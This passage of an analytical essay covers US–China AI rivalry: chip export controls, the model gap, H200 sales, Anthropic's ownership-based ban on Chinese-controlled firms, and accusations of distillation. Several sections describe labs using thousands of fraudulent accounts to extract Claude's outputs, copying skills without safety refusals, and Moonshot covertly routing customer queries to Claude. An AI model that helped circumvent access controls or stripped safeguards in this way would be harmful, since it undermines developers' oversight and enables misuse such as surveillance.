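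Chinese executives also describe the chip shortage as a handicap. CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* quotes DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, as saying in July 2024 that the bans on advanced chips were the company's problem and that money never had been. Liang has also said the restrictions force Chinese companies to use two to four times as much computing power for the same results. In May 2025 Wang Qi, a vice-president in Tencent's cloud business, called limited chips and computing resources the most severe problem.

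These statements support the case for controls, but they conflict with Amodei's claim that DeepSeek was barely short of chips. Scarcity probably affected what DeepSeek's engineers worked on, since a company that can't buy a larger cluster has a strong reason to work on the key-value cache. But the Brookings objection succeeds only if the extra efficiency outweighs the missing chips and stays in China. By an estimate discussed below, leading American developers had about 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones by late 2026. Even the largest of Amodei's compute multipliers, the occasional tenfold gains, would not make up for that difference.

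### How far behind are Chinese models?

The usual way to measure a gap is to ask how long ago the best models performed as well as the follower's best model does now. scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calls this the backward-looking gap and contrasts it with the time the follower will need to reach today's frontier. Governments mostly want to know the second number, but that requires a forecast, so almost all published figures give the first. They also compare different sets of models:

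- **Open and closed models in general.** Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been an average of four months behind closed ones since January. It used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score. Its method is generous to the followers. As *Open models lag closed models by 4 months*, Epoch's own account of the method, explains, an open model counts as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of statistical samples. If its estimated score has to be strictly higher, the gap is six months.
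- **Chinese and American models.** Many leading open-weight models are Chinese, but the two categories are not the same. Epoch's average for Chinese models, whether open or closed, is about seven months, according to ChinaTalk.
- **Hacking and defence against it.** In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, 6 to 7 months behind the closed frontier in cyber capabilities.
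- **Models tested by the British government.** The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models for dangerous abilities such as hacking, estimated that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 its estimate had been six to ten months, NDTV reported.

The smallest figure cited for the gap between the best American and Chinese models is also the least informative. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the gap at 2.7%, according to The Next Web (2026). In March, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 1,503 on Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which, and ByteDance's best model scored 1,464. Arena's scale has no natural zero, so a percentage difference means little. A difference of 39 points means that people would prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time. The preference may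 be this slight because many everyday questions are too easy to separate the two models, and it doesn't show how many months ByteDance would need to catch up.

The real gap may be larger than these figures. Epoch dates a model from its public release, but Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models in-house for months, while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk adds about two months for this. Developers can also prepare for public tests. *How far behind are open models*, a May 2026 analysis on the forum LessWrong, found a gap almost twice as large on private tests. Some of that difference may come from the companies that host Chinese models for private testers, since a badly configured host can lower a model's score.

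Moonshot's Kimi K3 made the narrow gap between American and Chinese models a political issue in July 2026. In a statement on 27 July, Amodei opposed a ban on Chinese open-weight models and asked for tighter chip controls instead, a position that follows from his DeepSeek essay. A ban would change which models American companies use, but it would not reduce the number of chips Chinese developers have.

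Kimi K3 is weak evidence that Chinese companies can manage without American hardware. American officials and news reports had claimed that both Moonshot and DeepSeek trained models on Blackwell chips, which came after Hopper and which the United States has never allowed Nvidia to sell to China. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* described new research that found numerical patterns in the published weights of leading Chinese models that suggest training on Blackwell chips. The patterns can't show whether a developer smuggled the chips or rented them abroad, which was legal at the time.

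### Why the gap stayed small

In January 2025 Amodei estimated that DeepSeek was 7 to 10 months behind American models and had a third to a half as many chips as a major American company. By late 2026 the best Chinese models were still about six or seven months behind, while the leading American developers had about 16 times as much compute as the leading Chinese ones. The comparison is loose because the 2025 estimate covers only one Chinese company, but the gap in chips grew, as Amodei had predicted, while the gap in models did not.

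The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, has tried to explain this. According to ChinaTalk, the institute estimated that a 16-fold advantage in compute should produce a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation lets Chinese developers close about half of that gap.

Amodei's own numbers give a similar lead. To reach today's American frontier, a Chinese developer needs the equivalent of 16 times its present compute. If each year algorithms and engineering make each chip four times as productive and the developer's stock of chips also quadruples, the developer catches up in 12 months. If its stock of chips doesn't grow, catching up takes 24 months. How fast China can add chips therefore matters as much as how many it has now.

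The estimate for distillation is much less certain because the Institute for Progress had little evidence to work from, some of it from DeepSeek's own experiments in distilling R1. ChinaTalk suspects that Chinese developers also gain in other ways from being a few months behind, such as buying training data after the price has fallen. Compute may also matter less than Amodei thinks, which would explain a small gap equally well. If American companies manage to stop most distillation, the gap should widen towards 13 months on the Institute's account. If it stays at six months instead, the case for chip controls will be much weaker.

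For now, a six-month gap doesn't show whether the controls have failed or succeeded, because nobody can measure how Chinese companies would have done without them. With unlimited access to Nvidia's chips, they might have drawn level or gone ahead. Anthropic called the controls "incredibly successful" in May 2026, but the evidence of success is much stronger for chips than for models.

Even the shortage of chips has more than one cause. Kyle Chan, a Brookings researcher, told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese developers are short of compute because of both export controls and limited capital. Epoch AI calculated in *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000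 Hours. They could not have bought as many chips as their American competitors even without the controls, though large companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance could have bought far more than they did.

### Where China gets its compute

The United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China. The gap between the leading developers is smaller, at 16-fold, mainly because China doesn't rely only on its own production. 80,000 Hours expects American chips to supply about two-thirds of China's AI compute by the end of 2027.

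China's chip industry can't buy ASML's most advanced lithography machines or make enough of the very fast memory that AI chips need. Huawei used Chinese-made memory in only about 16% of its AI chips in 2026, relying on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes for the rest. Feith (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee in June that China's best chips are falling further behind America's, in significant part because of the controls. That supports the op-ed's forecast.

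Amodei's essay was weaker on ways around the controls. It concentrated on smuggling, which does happen on a large scale. Anthropic noted that federal prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion in servers to China. That is more than the billion dollars Amodei thought smugglers could hide, though this alleged scheme was discovered. Enforcement can also work. Malaysia began requiring export permits after Washington threatened to restrict chip shipments there, and China's imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore then fell by about 80%.

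But Chinese companies got most of their American compute legally, by buying graphics cards just below the limits in the export rules. They bought more than a million of these in 2026, according to 80,000 Hours. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered over three million more, with a combined list price above $35 billion, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. So China can get millions of chips, though weaker ones than Amodei had in mind.

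The biggest source was chips rented in other countries. The export rules covered the sale of chips but not their remote use, so Chinese companies could train on the best Nvidia hardware as long as it stayed outside China. Tencent arranged to rent chips from the American company Oracle, and ByteDance runs a cluster in Norway. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, each carrying 15 hard drives of training data. They planned to train a model on about 300 rented servers and fly home with the result. Chinese companies that rented chips didn't need to hide them, though Amodei was right that $10 billion of chips would be hard to hide.

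On 16 November 2026, the US Department of Commerce acted on this. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) sets out the new rule. An exporter needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre anywhere in the world that gives companies headquartered in China more than a set amount of computing power. Judging by Nvidia's published speeds, the threshold equals about 760 H200s. The rule can also apply to chips already installed abroad if the data centre later starts serving such customers.

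Early reactions suggest the rule matters. Tencent's president said it "sets everyone back in China". The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule could cut Nvidia's data centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion the following year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Nvidia expected no loss, because it had other buyers waiting. If Nvidia is right, the controls cost it little and leave more chips for American developers.

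The controls may harm the United States more through Chinese retaliation. China restricts exports of rare earths, which American manufacturers need for missiles and drones, and American data centres depend on many Chinese components. In September 2026, NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* described this dependence as the main difficulty in tightening the controls. Beijing promised countermeasures after the November rule. Amodei did not discuss retaliation in the DeepSeek essay and treated the controls as though Washington could tighten them at will.

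### The H200 decision

In December 2025, while American officials were closing some routes for chips to reach China, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers there. The H200 is almost six times as powerful as the H20, the best chip Nvidia could legally sell in China until then, according to Business Day's *Alibaba and ByteDance move to secure Nvidia’s H200 chips* (2025). Oddly, the older and weaker H100 remained banned.

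The Commerce Department published the formal rule in January 2026. It now considered each licence application separately, where previously it had presumed it would refuse them. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), shipments to China could not exceed half the number that went to American customers. An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and the government collected a 25% tariff as they passed through the country.

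Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had lobbied for the change. He argued that keeping American chipmakers out of China would help their Chinese competitors. Chinese developers who couldn't buy Nvidia's chips would have to buy Huawei's, which would fund Huawei's next generation of chips. They would also write their software for Huawei's hardware, making them less likely to return to Nvidia. Nvidia had an obvious commercial interest in this argument, but some officials came to a similar view. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, they concluded that selling the H200 while holding back newer chips could slow China's drive for independence without giving up the American lead.

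Amodei attacked the decision at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 20 January. He called it crazy and told Bloomberg that it had "incredible national security implications" and was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". The comparison is poor, because an H200 is one input among many and most of the approved buyers would have used it for ordinary commercial services. It is also two generations behind Nvidia's best chips, as The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* noted. His worry makes more sense as a point about the number of chips. By November 2026 about 600,000 H200s were held in Hong Kong pending permission to enter mainland China. That is twelve times the number of chips DeepSeek reportedly had when it trained V3, and most of DeepSeek's were probably worse.

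The chips were held up because Beijing would not let them in. It had already told Chinese companies to stop buying the H20 in 2025, when Nvidia had promised them about 700,000, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia's H20 AI chips for China stuck in limbo after Beijing ban*. Reuters' *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025) reported that in December 2025 Nvidia planned to deliver 40,000 to 80,000 H200s by mid-February, but needed Beijing's approval. By July 2026 Chinese officials were reportedly ready to approve limited purchases, a total of fewer than 200,000 chips. They wanted companies to train models on the H200s and run the finished models on Chinese chips.

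Nvidia has not published how many H200 chips reached China. CNA reported that several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, and that small quantities had come in through intermediaries. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper sales to China in the quarter to October 2026, about 2% of its revenue. A year earlier, an eight-chip H200 server had sold for roughly $300,000 in mainland China. At that price, $2.4 billion would buy about 64,000 chips, though some of the revenue may have come from other Hopper products. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped these shipments but did not explain why.

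The episode undermines Huang's argument. Beijing's behaviour suggests that Chinese officials agree with him that imported chips would hold back their own industry, which is presumably why they kept most of them out. So Washington can't slow Huawei down just by offering to sell, because Beijing can accept American chips for training, where Huawei is weakest, and reserve the rest of the market for Huawei. Anthropic also points out that China began spending heavily on chipmaking years before the controls, so it is hard to blame the controls for China's ambition to do without American suppliers.

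Amodei opposed selling H200 chips to China, and few of them arrived, but this doesn't quite vindicate him. In the DeepSeek essay, he called well-enforced export controls the only thing that could keep China from getting millions of chips, yet for most of 2026 the Chinese government did more than the American one to keep H200s out.

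## The closure of Claude to Chinese-controlled firms

On 4 September 2025, Anthropic closed Claude to firms under Chinese control, wherever they operate. This is the only one of its measures on China that Anthropic could take alone and at its own expense, since it can only lobby over who buys Nvidia's chips.

### What the rule covers

Anthropic's terms of service already barred the use of Claude in China and certain other places. Because the restriction depended on location, a Chinese company could become a customer through a subsidiary in another country, and Anthropic said that companies were doing this. The Financial Times pointed to a growing number of Chinese subsidiaries in Singapore, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority-controlled by China, Russia, Iran, and North Korea*.

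The new rule shuts out any organisation whose ownership makes it subject to control from a place where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. Anthropic said this includes any firm that companies headquartered in such places own more than 50% of, directly or indirectly. The rule took effect immediately and also covers firms that use Claude through a cloud provider.

Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) called this the first time an American AI company had limited sales to China. That isn't quite right, since Anthropic's own terms had already done so. The ownership test was the new part. Here is how it would apply to some invented firms:

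- A Chinese games company owns all of a studio in Singapore. Before September 2025 the studio could have argued that it was a Singaporean company working in Singapore. Now it can't use Claude.
- A Chinese carmaker and a German one each own half of a joint venture in Germany. The Chinese share is exactly 50%, so the venture passes the numerical test. But Anthropic offered that test as one example of control, and the Chinese partner might control the venture in some other way, for instance through a right to appoint its chief executive. Anthropic did not say how it would decide such a case.
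- Three unrelated Chinese companies each own 20% of a software firm in Dubai. Together they own 60%, and Anthropic's wording, which refers to "companies" in the plural, suggests adding the shares up. Yet if the three don't act together, nobody in China controls the firm, and control is the reason for the rule.

Indirect ownership is even harder to assess. Suppose a Chinese company owns 60% of a holding company in Luxembourg, which owns 80% of a firm in Singapore. Multiplying the shares gives the Chinese company 48% of the Singapore firm, which is under the threshold. But the Chinese company controls the holding company, which controls the firm, so anyone who traces control through the chain will consider the firm Chinese. The numerical test also counts only shares held by companies, so it is unclear how it treats a London firm owned by one person in Shanghai.

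The US Treasury faces the same problems with sanctions, which extend to firms that sanctioned people or companies own. Its threshold is 50% or more, so it covers an evenly split joint venture, and it adds separate owners' shares together. Anthropic's announcement contained no comparable rules for counting shares. Some vagueness helps Anthropic, because nobody can arrange a firm's ownership to fall just below a limit that Anthropic hasn't defined. However, an honest firm with a Chinese investor may not be able to tell whether it can build a product on Claude.

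### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's main argument was that Chinese law may require companies under Chinese control to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that these companies find this hard to refuse wherever they operate and whatever their staff would prefer. On this view, a subsidiary in Singapore is no safer a customer than its parent in Beijing. Anthropic also feared that such firms would use Claude to build products for hostile armies and intelligence services, or distil it to improve their own models.

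The legal argument is sound, but the ban also covers many harmless customers, such as games studios, which have little that an intelligence service would want. Anthropic could have refused only firms with military links, but they would be difficult to identify. Semafor, citing The Wall Street Journal, noted that a wide range of Chinese companies help the army adopt new technology, from underwater drones to combat decision-making. An ownership test is crude, but Anthropic can apply it using company records.

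Evidence of military use has since appeared. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes misuse of Claude that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. In one case, a user probably affiliated with the People's Liberation Army asked Kimi, Moonshot's chatbot, whether a person tracked across hundreds of cameras in Chengdu was behaving abnormally. Anthropic says Moonshot was secretly passing some of its customers' questions to Claude and presenting the answers as Kimi's, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*.

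The case supports Anthropic's fear that a Chinese company's access to Claude can end up serving the security services. Through the same access, material from a Chinese police system and working credentials for a Russian government database reached Anthropic's servers, a flow of sensitive data that Anthropic had not warned about.

An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the closure would reduce revenue by "the low hundreds of millions of dollars", Semafor reported. The executive also expected to lose some business to competitors. The executive apparently did not say over what period the revenue would be lost. Anthropic had announced that same week that its revenue was running at more than $5 billion a year, so a loss of $200 million a year would have been about 4%.

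### How distillation weakens chip controls

Distillation weakens chip controls because a developer that distils Claude benefits from computation that Anthropic has already done. Khaleej Times' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that a former Alibaba engineer told Reuters the appeal is being able to reuse the result of one expensive query. Claude's answers are also harder to intercept at customs than servers, since a million worked answers would fit on a laptop.

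Distillation helps more with post-training a model than with pretraining it. Pretraining gives a model its basic abilities and takes a great deal of compute, and post-training then teaches it to do particular tasks well. Kyle Chan of Brookings said in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that measures against distillation mostly affect post-training, and therefore the smaller releases between flagship models. A shortage of compute mostly affects the big pretraining runs. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and official documents, and reported that distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced chips.

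In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic argued that distillation strengthens the case for the controls. It said that people who can't see the distillation wrongly take Chinese progress as proof that the controls have failed, and that large-scale distillation itself requires advanced chips.

The claim about Chinese progress is fair if distillation accounts for a good part of it. The Institute for Progress thinks it does, but its evidence is thin. The claim about chips is weaker, because distillation takes fewer of them. The argument also risks becoming impossible to refute if its supporters treat slow Chinese progress as evidence that the controls work, and fast progress as evidence that China is distilling and Washington should tighten the controls.

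Anthropic also opposes distillation on safety grounds, saying that distilled models are unlikely to keep the safeguards that stop people from using Claude to develop biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. This is plausible, since a developer can copy Claude's programming skill without copying its refusals. The danger then depends on whether the developer adds safeguards of its own. DeepSeek apparently wanted its model to observe political limits, since Anthropic says the company used Claude to write replies about dissidents and party leaders that would satisfy Chinese censors.

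### The accusations of 2026

Anthropic made its accusations three times. In February it named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, saying they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in total. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* reported that Anthropic wrote to two senators on 10 June, accusing Alibaba of using almost 25,000 accounts in the largest distillation campaign Anthropic had yet seen. The September report named seven Chinese laboratories, and Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) gives the report's figures for four of them. In the table, an exchange is one request to Claude and the answer to it.

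| Accusation | Laboratory | Exchanges | Period |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February 2026 | DeepSeek | over 150,000 | not stated |
| February 2026 | Moonshot | over 3.4 million | not stated |
| February 2026 | MiniMax | over 13 million | not stated |
| June 2026 | Alibaba | 28.8 million | 22 April to 5 June |
| September 2026 | Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July |
| September 2026 | Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July |
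| September 2026 | DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| September 2026 | Zhipu (Z.ai) | over 3.4 million | June and July |

All these numbers come from Anthropic, which has the records and an interest in the outcome. It said it had traced the February campaigns with high confidence, in some cases with help from other companies that had seen the same users. OpenAI has separately accused people associated with Moonshot of extracting protected reasoning from its models. The Chinese documents Reuters reviewed show that distilling American models is now ordinary industrial practice in China, with software to automate it and specialist workers to prepare the material. None of this confirms Anthropic's count for any one laboratory.

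The number of exchanges is also a poor measure of how much a laboratory gained. Anthropic says Alibaba used Claude not only for distillation but also to help build its training systems and do research on model design. Those exchanges may have been worth more than the same number of copied answers. The laboratories' behavior is better evidence that Claude mattered. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

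Moonshot denies that distillation produced the gains in Kimi K3. In July it told a Chinese newspaper that the gains came from original changes to the model's architecture. It could be right about the architecture and still have trained on Claude's answers, since a new architecture and better training data each improve a model.

### Washington's response

In an April 2026 memo to federal agencies, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, accused actors based mostly in China of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns," according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). ASIS International reported that he planned to share information with American AI companies and help them coordinate, while the administration looked for ways to hold the foreign actors accountable.

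In its June letter, Anthropic also asked Congress to make it easier for American laboratories to share information about threats, to close the gaps in the chip controls, and to penalise the Chinese laboratories responsible. Eastland's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of 'illicitly' accessing Claude AI model* reports that Senators Bill Hagerty, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, were preparing an amendment to the annual defence bill that would blacklist or sanction offending firms. A bipartisan pair in the House had a similar bill.

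In July, after the release of Kimi K3, a senior White House official said Moonshot had built it by covertly copying Anthropic's most advanced model, as CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* reported. The evidence Anthropic later published gives this claim only doubtful support. According to its September report, only one distillation case involved its two most powerful classes of model, Fable and Mythos. That case may well have been Zhipu's attempt to distill Fable, which Infobae says Zhipu gave up. Most of the customer questions Moonshot relayed went to Opus, a less advanced line.

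Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions the same month and raised the possibility of putting offenders on the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that American exporters need a licence to supply. On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory naming six firms: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu. The agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

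They also called distillation the core of these companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement", CyberScoop reported. That is hard to reconcile with the view of Chan and Reuters that flagship models still depend on large amounts of compute. Knowing about the campaigns is also much less than directing them. The documents Reuters found show Beijing encouraging distillation to give manufacturers cheaper AI, which doesn't amount to an instruction to copy Claude.

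The advisory recommended defences to American companies but imposed no penalties. When Reuters asked the Commerce Department in mid-November about distillation, the department pointed to earlier statements by officials, including Bessent. Sanctions seem to have been only a threat at that point, and the government's most forceful step had been the new rule on overseas data centres.

### Beijing's denial

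China's Ministry of Commerce had already rejected the charge in July, and it answered the advisory within a day. It said the accusations had no basis in fact or law, in a statement carried in Global Times' *China rejects US claim of AI distillation*. The ministry described distillation as a neutral method that developers use everywhere, including in the United States, and said American companies have disclosed in their own research reports that they distilled Chinese models. It accused Washington of using its security agencies to protect private businesses. It complained that some American AI companies put "overly broad geographic restrictions" in their user agreements, which sounds like a reference to rules such as Anthropic's.

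Anthropic says that distillation is a legitimate technique and that frontier laboratories routinely distil their own models. It objects to laboratories that open false accounts to train on a model they have no permission to use. An American company that trains on the outputs of a Chinese open-weight model is usually in a different position, because the Chinese developer chose to release the model.

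The ministry has a stronger case on the law. Distillation isn't illegal in itself, and breaking a company's terms of service is normally a matter between the company and its customer. Even Bessent limited his threat to distillation that amounts to intellectual property theft, and he didn't say what would qualify. At a meeting in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials told their American counterparts they were open to acting against such theft but promised nothing specific.

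Anthropic is in an awkward position to complain about others training on its work. Universal Music Publishing Group and two other music publishers are suing it for copying song lyrics to train Claude, and one of their claims covers more than 20,000 songs and seeks over $3 billion. Anthropic says this was fair use. The disputes differ in that the publishers don't accuse Anthropic of opening false accounts to get the lyrics, but both involve a company training a model on material whose owner objects.

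### Did the closure work?

The rule probably ended most sales to Chinese-owned firms that had been using Claude under their own names, as they would have had little reason to contest it. It did not stop distillation. If Anthropic counted Alibaba's traffic the same way in June and September, at least 122 million of the 151 million exchanges took place after 5 June, or about 2.2 million a day. That is more than three times the rate Anthropic had reported to the senators. DeepSeek's average daily traffic in its July campaign was more than five times the total Anthropic had attributed to it in February.

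A laboratory willing to open thousands of false accounts was already breaking Anthropic's terms, so stricter terms gave it no new reason to stop. Rules for customers also can't stop a company that gets Claude's answers without becoming a customer. According to Anthropic, SenseTime trained on records of Claude's answers that it had bought from data vendors.

When the rule came out, The Decoder noted that Chinese companies had good models of their own and doubted that the rule would matter much in China until American models trained on banned chips were well ahead. The scale of the distillation suggests that Chinese companies wanted Claude much sooner than that.

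Technical safeguards seem to have done better. On 26 November 2026 Reuters reported that Zhipu had fallen behind with its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, partly because American safeguards against distillation had become more effective, and that these safeguards had slowed Moonshot too (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times). The report relies on a handful of anonymous sources, and a company with a late product has a motive to blame someone else. But Zhipu had planned the release for November, and the new limits on overseas computing took effect only on 19 November, so those limits can't explain much of the original delay.

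Moonshot switched to distilling models from Google and Meta, one of Reuters' sources said. So a closure by one laboratory partly moves the problem to other laboratories, and its value depends on what they do.

The other American laboratories have largely joined Anthropic in acting against distillation. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google share information about distillation attempts that break their terms, though Anthropic believes that antitrust law makes this harder. There is no public sign that any of the other laboratories has also restricted access by ownership. OpenAI blocks ChatGPT in China, as Anthropic blocks Claude, but that restriction depends on location. A Chinese-owned firm in Singapore that lost access to Claude in 2025 could probably have bought access to a comparable American model the same week.

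That weakens the national security case more than it weakens the case about distillation. Safeguards on Claude still protect what is distinctive about it, even when its competitors are less careful. But a firm that wants an AI model to help write software for an army could use another model.

### The charge of commercial motive

Some critics think Anthropic's policy on China mainly serves its business interests. Liu Shaoshan, a director at an AI and robotics institute in Shenzhen, suggested that Amodei wants restrictions because Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. The American investor Chamath Palihapitiya thinks Amodei is trying to consolidate control over the technology rather than make it safe. Both remarks come from ChinaTechNews (2026), which summarised a report in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper with its own interest in the dispute.

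The charge has some merit. Chinese developers give away models that do much of what Claude does, or sell them for far less, and Anthropic is open about its concern over this competition. When it announced the ownership rule, it listed as one danger that Chinese-controlled firms might use Claude to "compete globally with trusted technology companies" from the United States and its allies. In the June letter, it complained that distillation turns American investment into a subsidy for geopolitical competitors. By then it was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors would want to know whether a competitor could copy its product cheaply.

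The planned listing doesn't explain much, however. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, told Fortune (2026) that Alibaba's distillation could help Anthropic's offering by making the company look strategically important, or hurt it by making investors doubt its future profits. He expected the doubt to matter more. If he was right, accusing Alibaba of the largest campaign yet was more likely to hurt the offering than help it. The ownership rule came more than a year before the listing, and Amodei had been calling for a coalition against China since October 2024, before DeepSeek became well known in the West.

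The ownership rule is also a clumsy way to protect a business. Anthropic's terms already prohibited the distillation it complained about, so it could have kept selling to Chinese-owned games studios and carmakers and banned any it caught copying. A company interested only in profit would probably have done that. Anthropic instead gave up the revenue from all of them, some of it to competitors. The loss was small for a company growing so fast, and a reputation for keeping China out may help it win American government customers, but the rule still doesn't look like a plan to make money.

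Amodei's quarrel with Nvidia is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. In November 2025 Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, which also uses Nvidia's chips. Two months later Amodei publicly attacked the H200 sales that Nvidia's chief executive had lobbied for. Few companies would antagonise a supplier and new investor just for appearances. But Anthropic also gains from the policy it was defending, since chips that Nvidia can't sell to Alibaba might go to American developers instead.

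The campaign against distillation is the weakest evidence of Anthropic's motive, because Anthropic would have run it to serve either the public interest or its own. OpenAI and Google fight distillation too, though they have not closed their services to Chinese-owned firms in the same way. The remedies Anthropic wants from Congress would also hinder its competitors. The July statement opposing a ban on Chinese open-weight models is stronger evidence, since such a ban would have removed some of Anthropic's cheapest competition in its home market.

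## Which safety research reaches every developer

Anthropic won't sell Claude to DeepSeek, but DeepSeek's engineers can read Anthropic's published safety research like anyone else, and Amodei hopes they do. He said so most directly in a ChinaTalk interview in February 2025, soon after his essay on DeepSeek. He mentioned three lines of Anthropic's work: interpretability, which studies what happens inside a model; constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow written principles; and methods for supervising AI systems as they grow more capable. He said he could only "hope that these ideas diffuse everywhere, including to China" and added, "I'd be happy to have DeepSeek copy these methods".

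### Whom the statements name

Amodei's other statements on spreading safety research are vaguer about who should benefit. In Part 2 of his pacing essay, he wrote that technical safety innovations, once published, "could be adopted by other companies". He did not say which companies, and his main example comes from recruiting, where Anthropic competes mostly with other American developers. Given what he had said about DeepSeek, it is fair to infer that the sentence covers Chinese companies, but the essay doesn't say so.

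Amodei had used similarly general language in March 2025 at a Council on Foreign Relations event, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. He called understanding the inside of a model "a public good that benefits everyone" and said Anthropic had published all its interpretability work so that others could use it. A month later, in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, he urged Google DeepMind and OpenAI to put more resources into the field. He also wanted a law requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, which "would allow companies to learn from each other". He had suggested this to California, but he thought other countries could copy it.

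Anthropic's statements that name China are mostly about talks or testing. In its May 2026 policy paper, Anthropic supported dialogue with Chinese experts on AI safety and wrote that a lead in AI "augments our ability to influence AI safety in China and elsewhere". That theory differs from the one Amodei gave ChinaTalk. A Chinese engineer can copy a good method from a paper whether or not its author is ahead in AI.

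Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder and then its head of policy, was more pessimistic about China's developers when he addressed a House committee in June 2025. In *Testimony of Jack Clark* (2025), he called AI "a proliferation problem as much as a great power competition problem", meaning that dangerous systems could spread widely regardless of who was ahead. He said "we can manage it at home, but can't manage it in China" about the risk that a model acts against its makers' wishes. He asked for stronger chip controls, more government testing of models, and faster adoption of AI by federal agencies, but did not suggest sending safety research to China.

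### How the race to the top works, and where it stops

Amodei's Race to the Top relies on pressure as well as publication. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few recruits have done this, he says, the other companies almost always become more interested in the practice. The threat of legislation also helps, because regulators have more reason to act against careless companies when a competitor is visibly more careful.

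Amodei's favourite example is the responsible scaling policy, which Anthropic introduced in September 2023. A company with such a policy measures how dangerous its models are becoming and commits in advance to stricter safeguards at each level of danger. Anthropic's third level, for instance, covers a model that could guide an unskilled person through biological weapons work that would otherwise require something like a doctorate in virology. Amodei told his audience at the Council on Foreign Relations that the other companies had followed within a few months. By Anthropic's count, over 16 frontier companies had committed to safety plans by the Paris summit of February 2025.

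Anthropic's example only partly explains the spread of the practice, since the British and South Korean governments had gathered those commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024. One came from a Chinese company, Zhipu, so governments extended the practice to China, at least on paper.

Amodei doesn't think the pressure works between the United States and China. He told ChinaTalk that Western companies can all be brought under the same law, while the two countries are in "Hobbesian international anarchy", with no authority over both. The other pressures are also weaker on Chinese developers. An engineer in Beijing who chooses Anthropic over Moonshot usually has to emigrate, and the ownership rule bars a Chinese company that would prefer a safer model from buying Claude. So Chinese developers get Anthropic's methods but face little of the pressure to use them.

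In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz infers that Anthropic pulls other companies into two races, one towards better practice and one towards superintelligence. He thinks this is a poor trade because he considers even Anthropic's practice "woefully inadequate". The trade looks even worse in China, where developers have a strong model in Claude to catch up with and distil, but few people who might hold them to Anthropic's standards.

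Amodei thought contact between researchers was the most promising route. He said any cooperation would probably come through "track-two" meetings, which bring together experts instead of officials, and described Chinese researchers as part of the same community as his own staff. Such meetings could provide some of what papers lack, such as practical advice on why a method failed, though experts can also stray into sharing capability insights.

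### What Anthropic publishes

In 2023 Anthropic described its approach as "releasing a steady stream of safety-oriented research". The work on interpretability shows how much another developer can take from it. As Amodei tells it, the research has gone roughly like this:

1. Researchers first looked at single neurons, the small units that make up a model. Most responded to a jumble of unrelated ideas, because a model stores more concepts than it has neurons.
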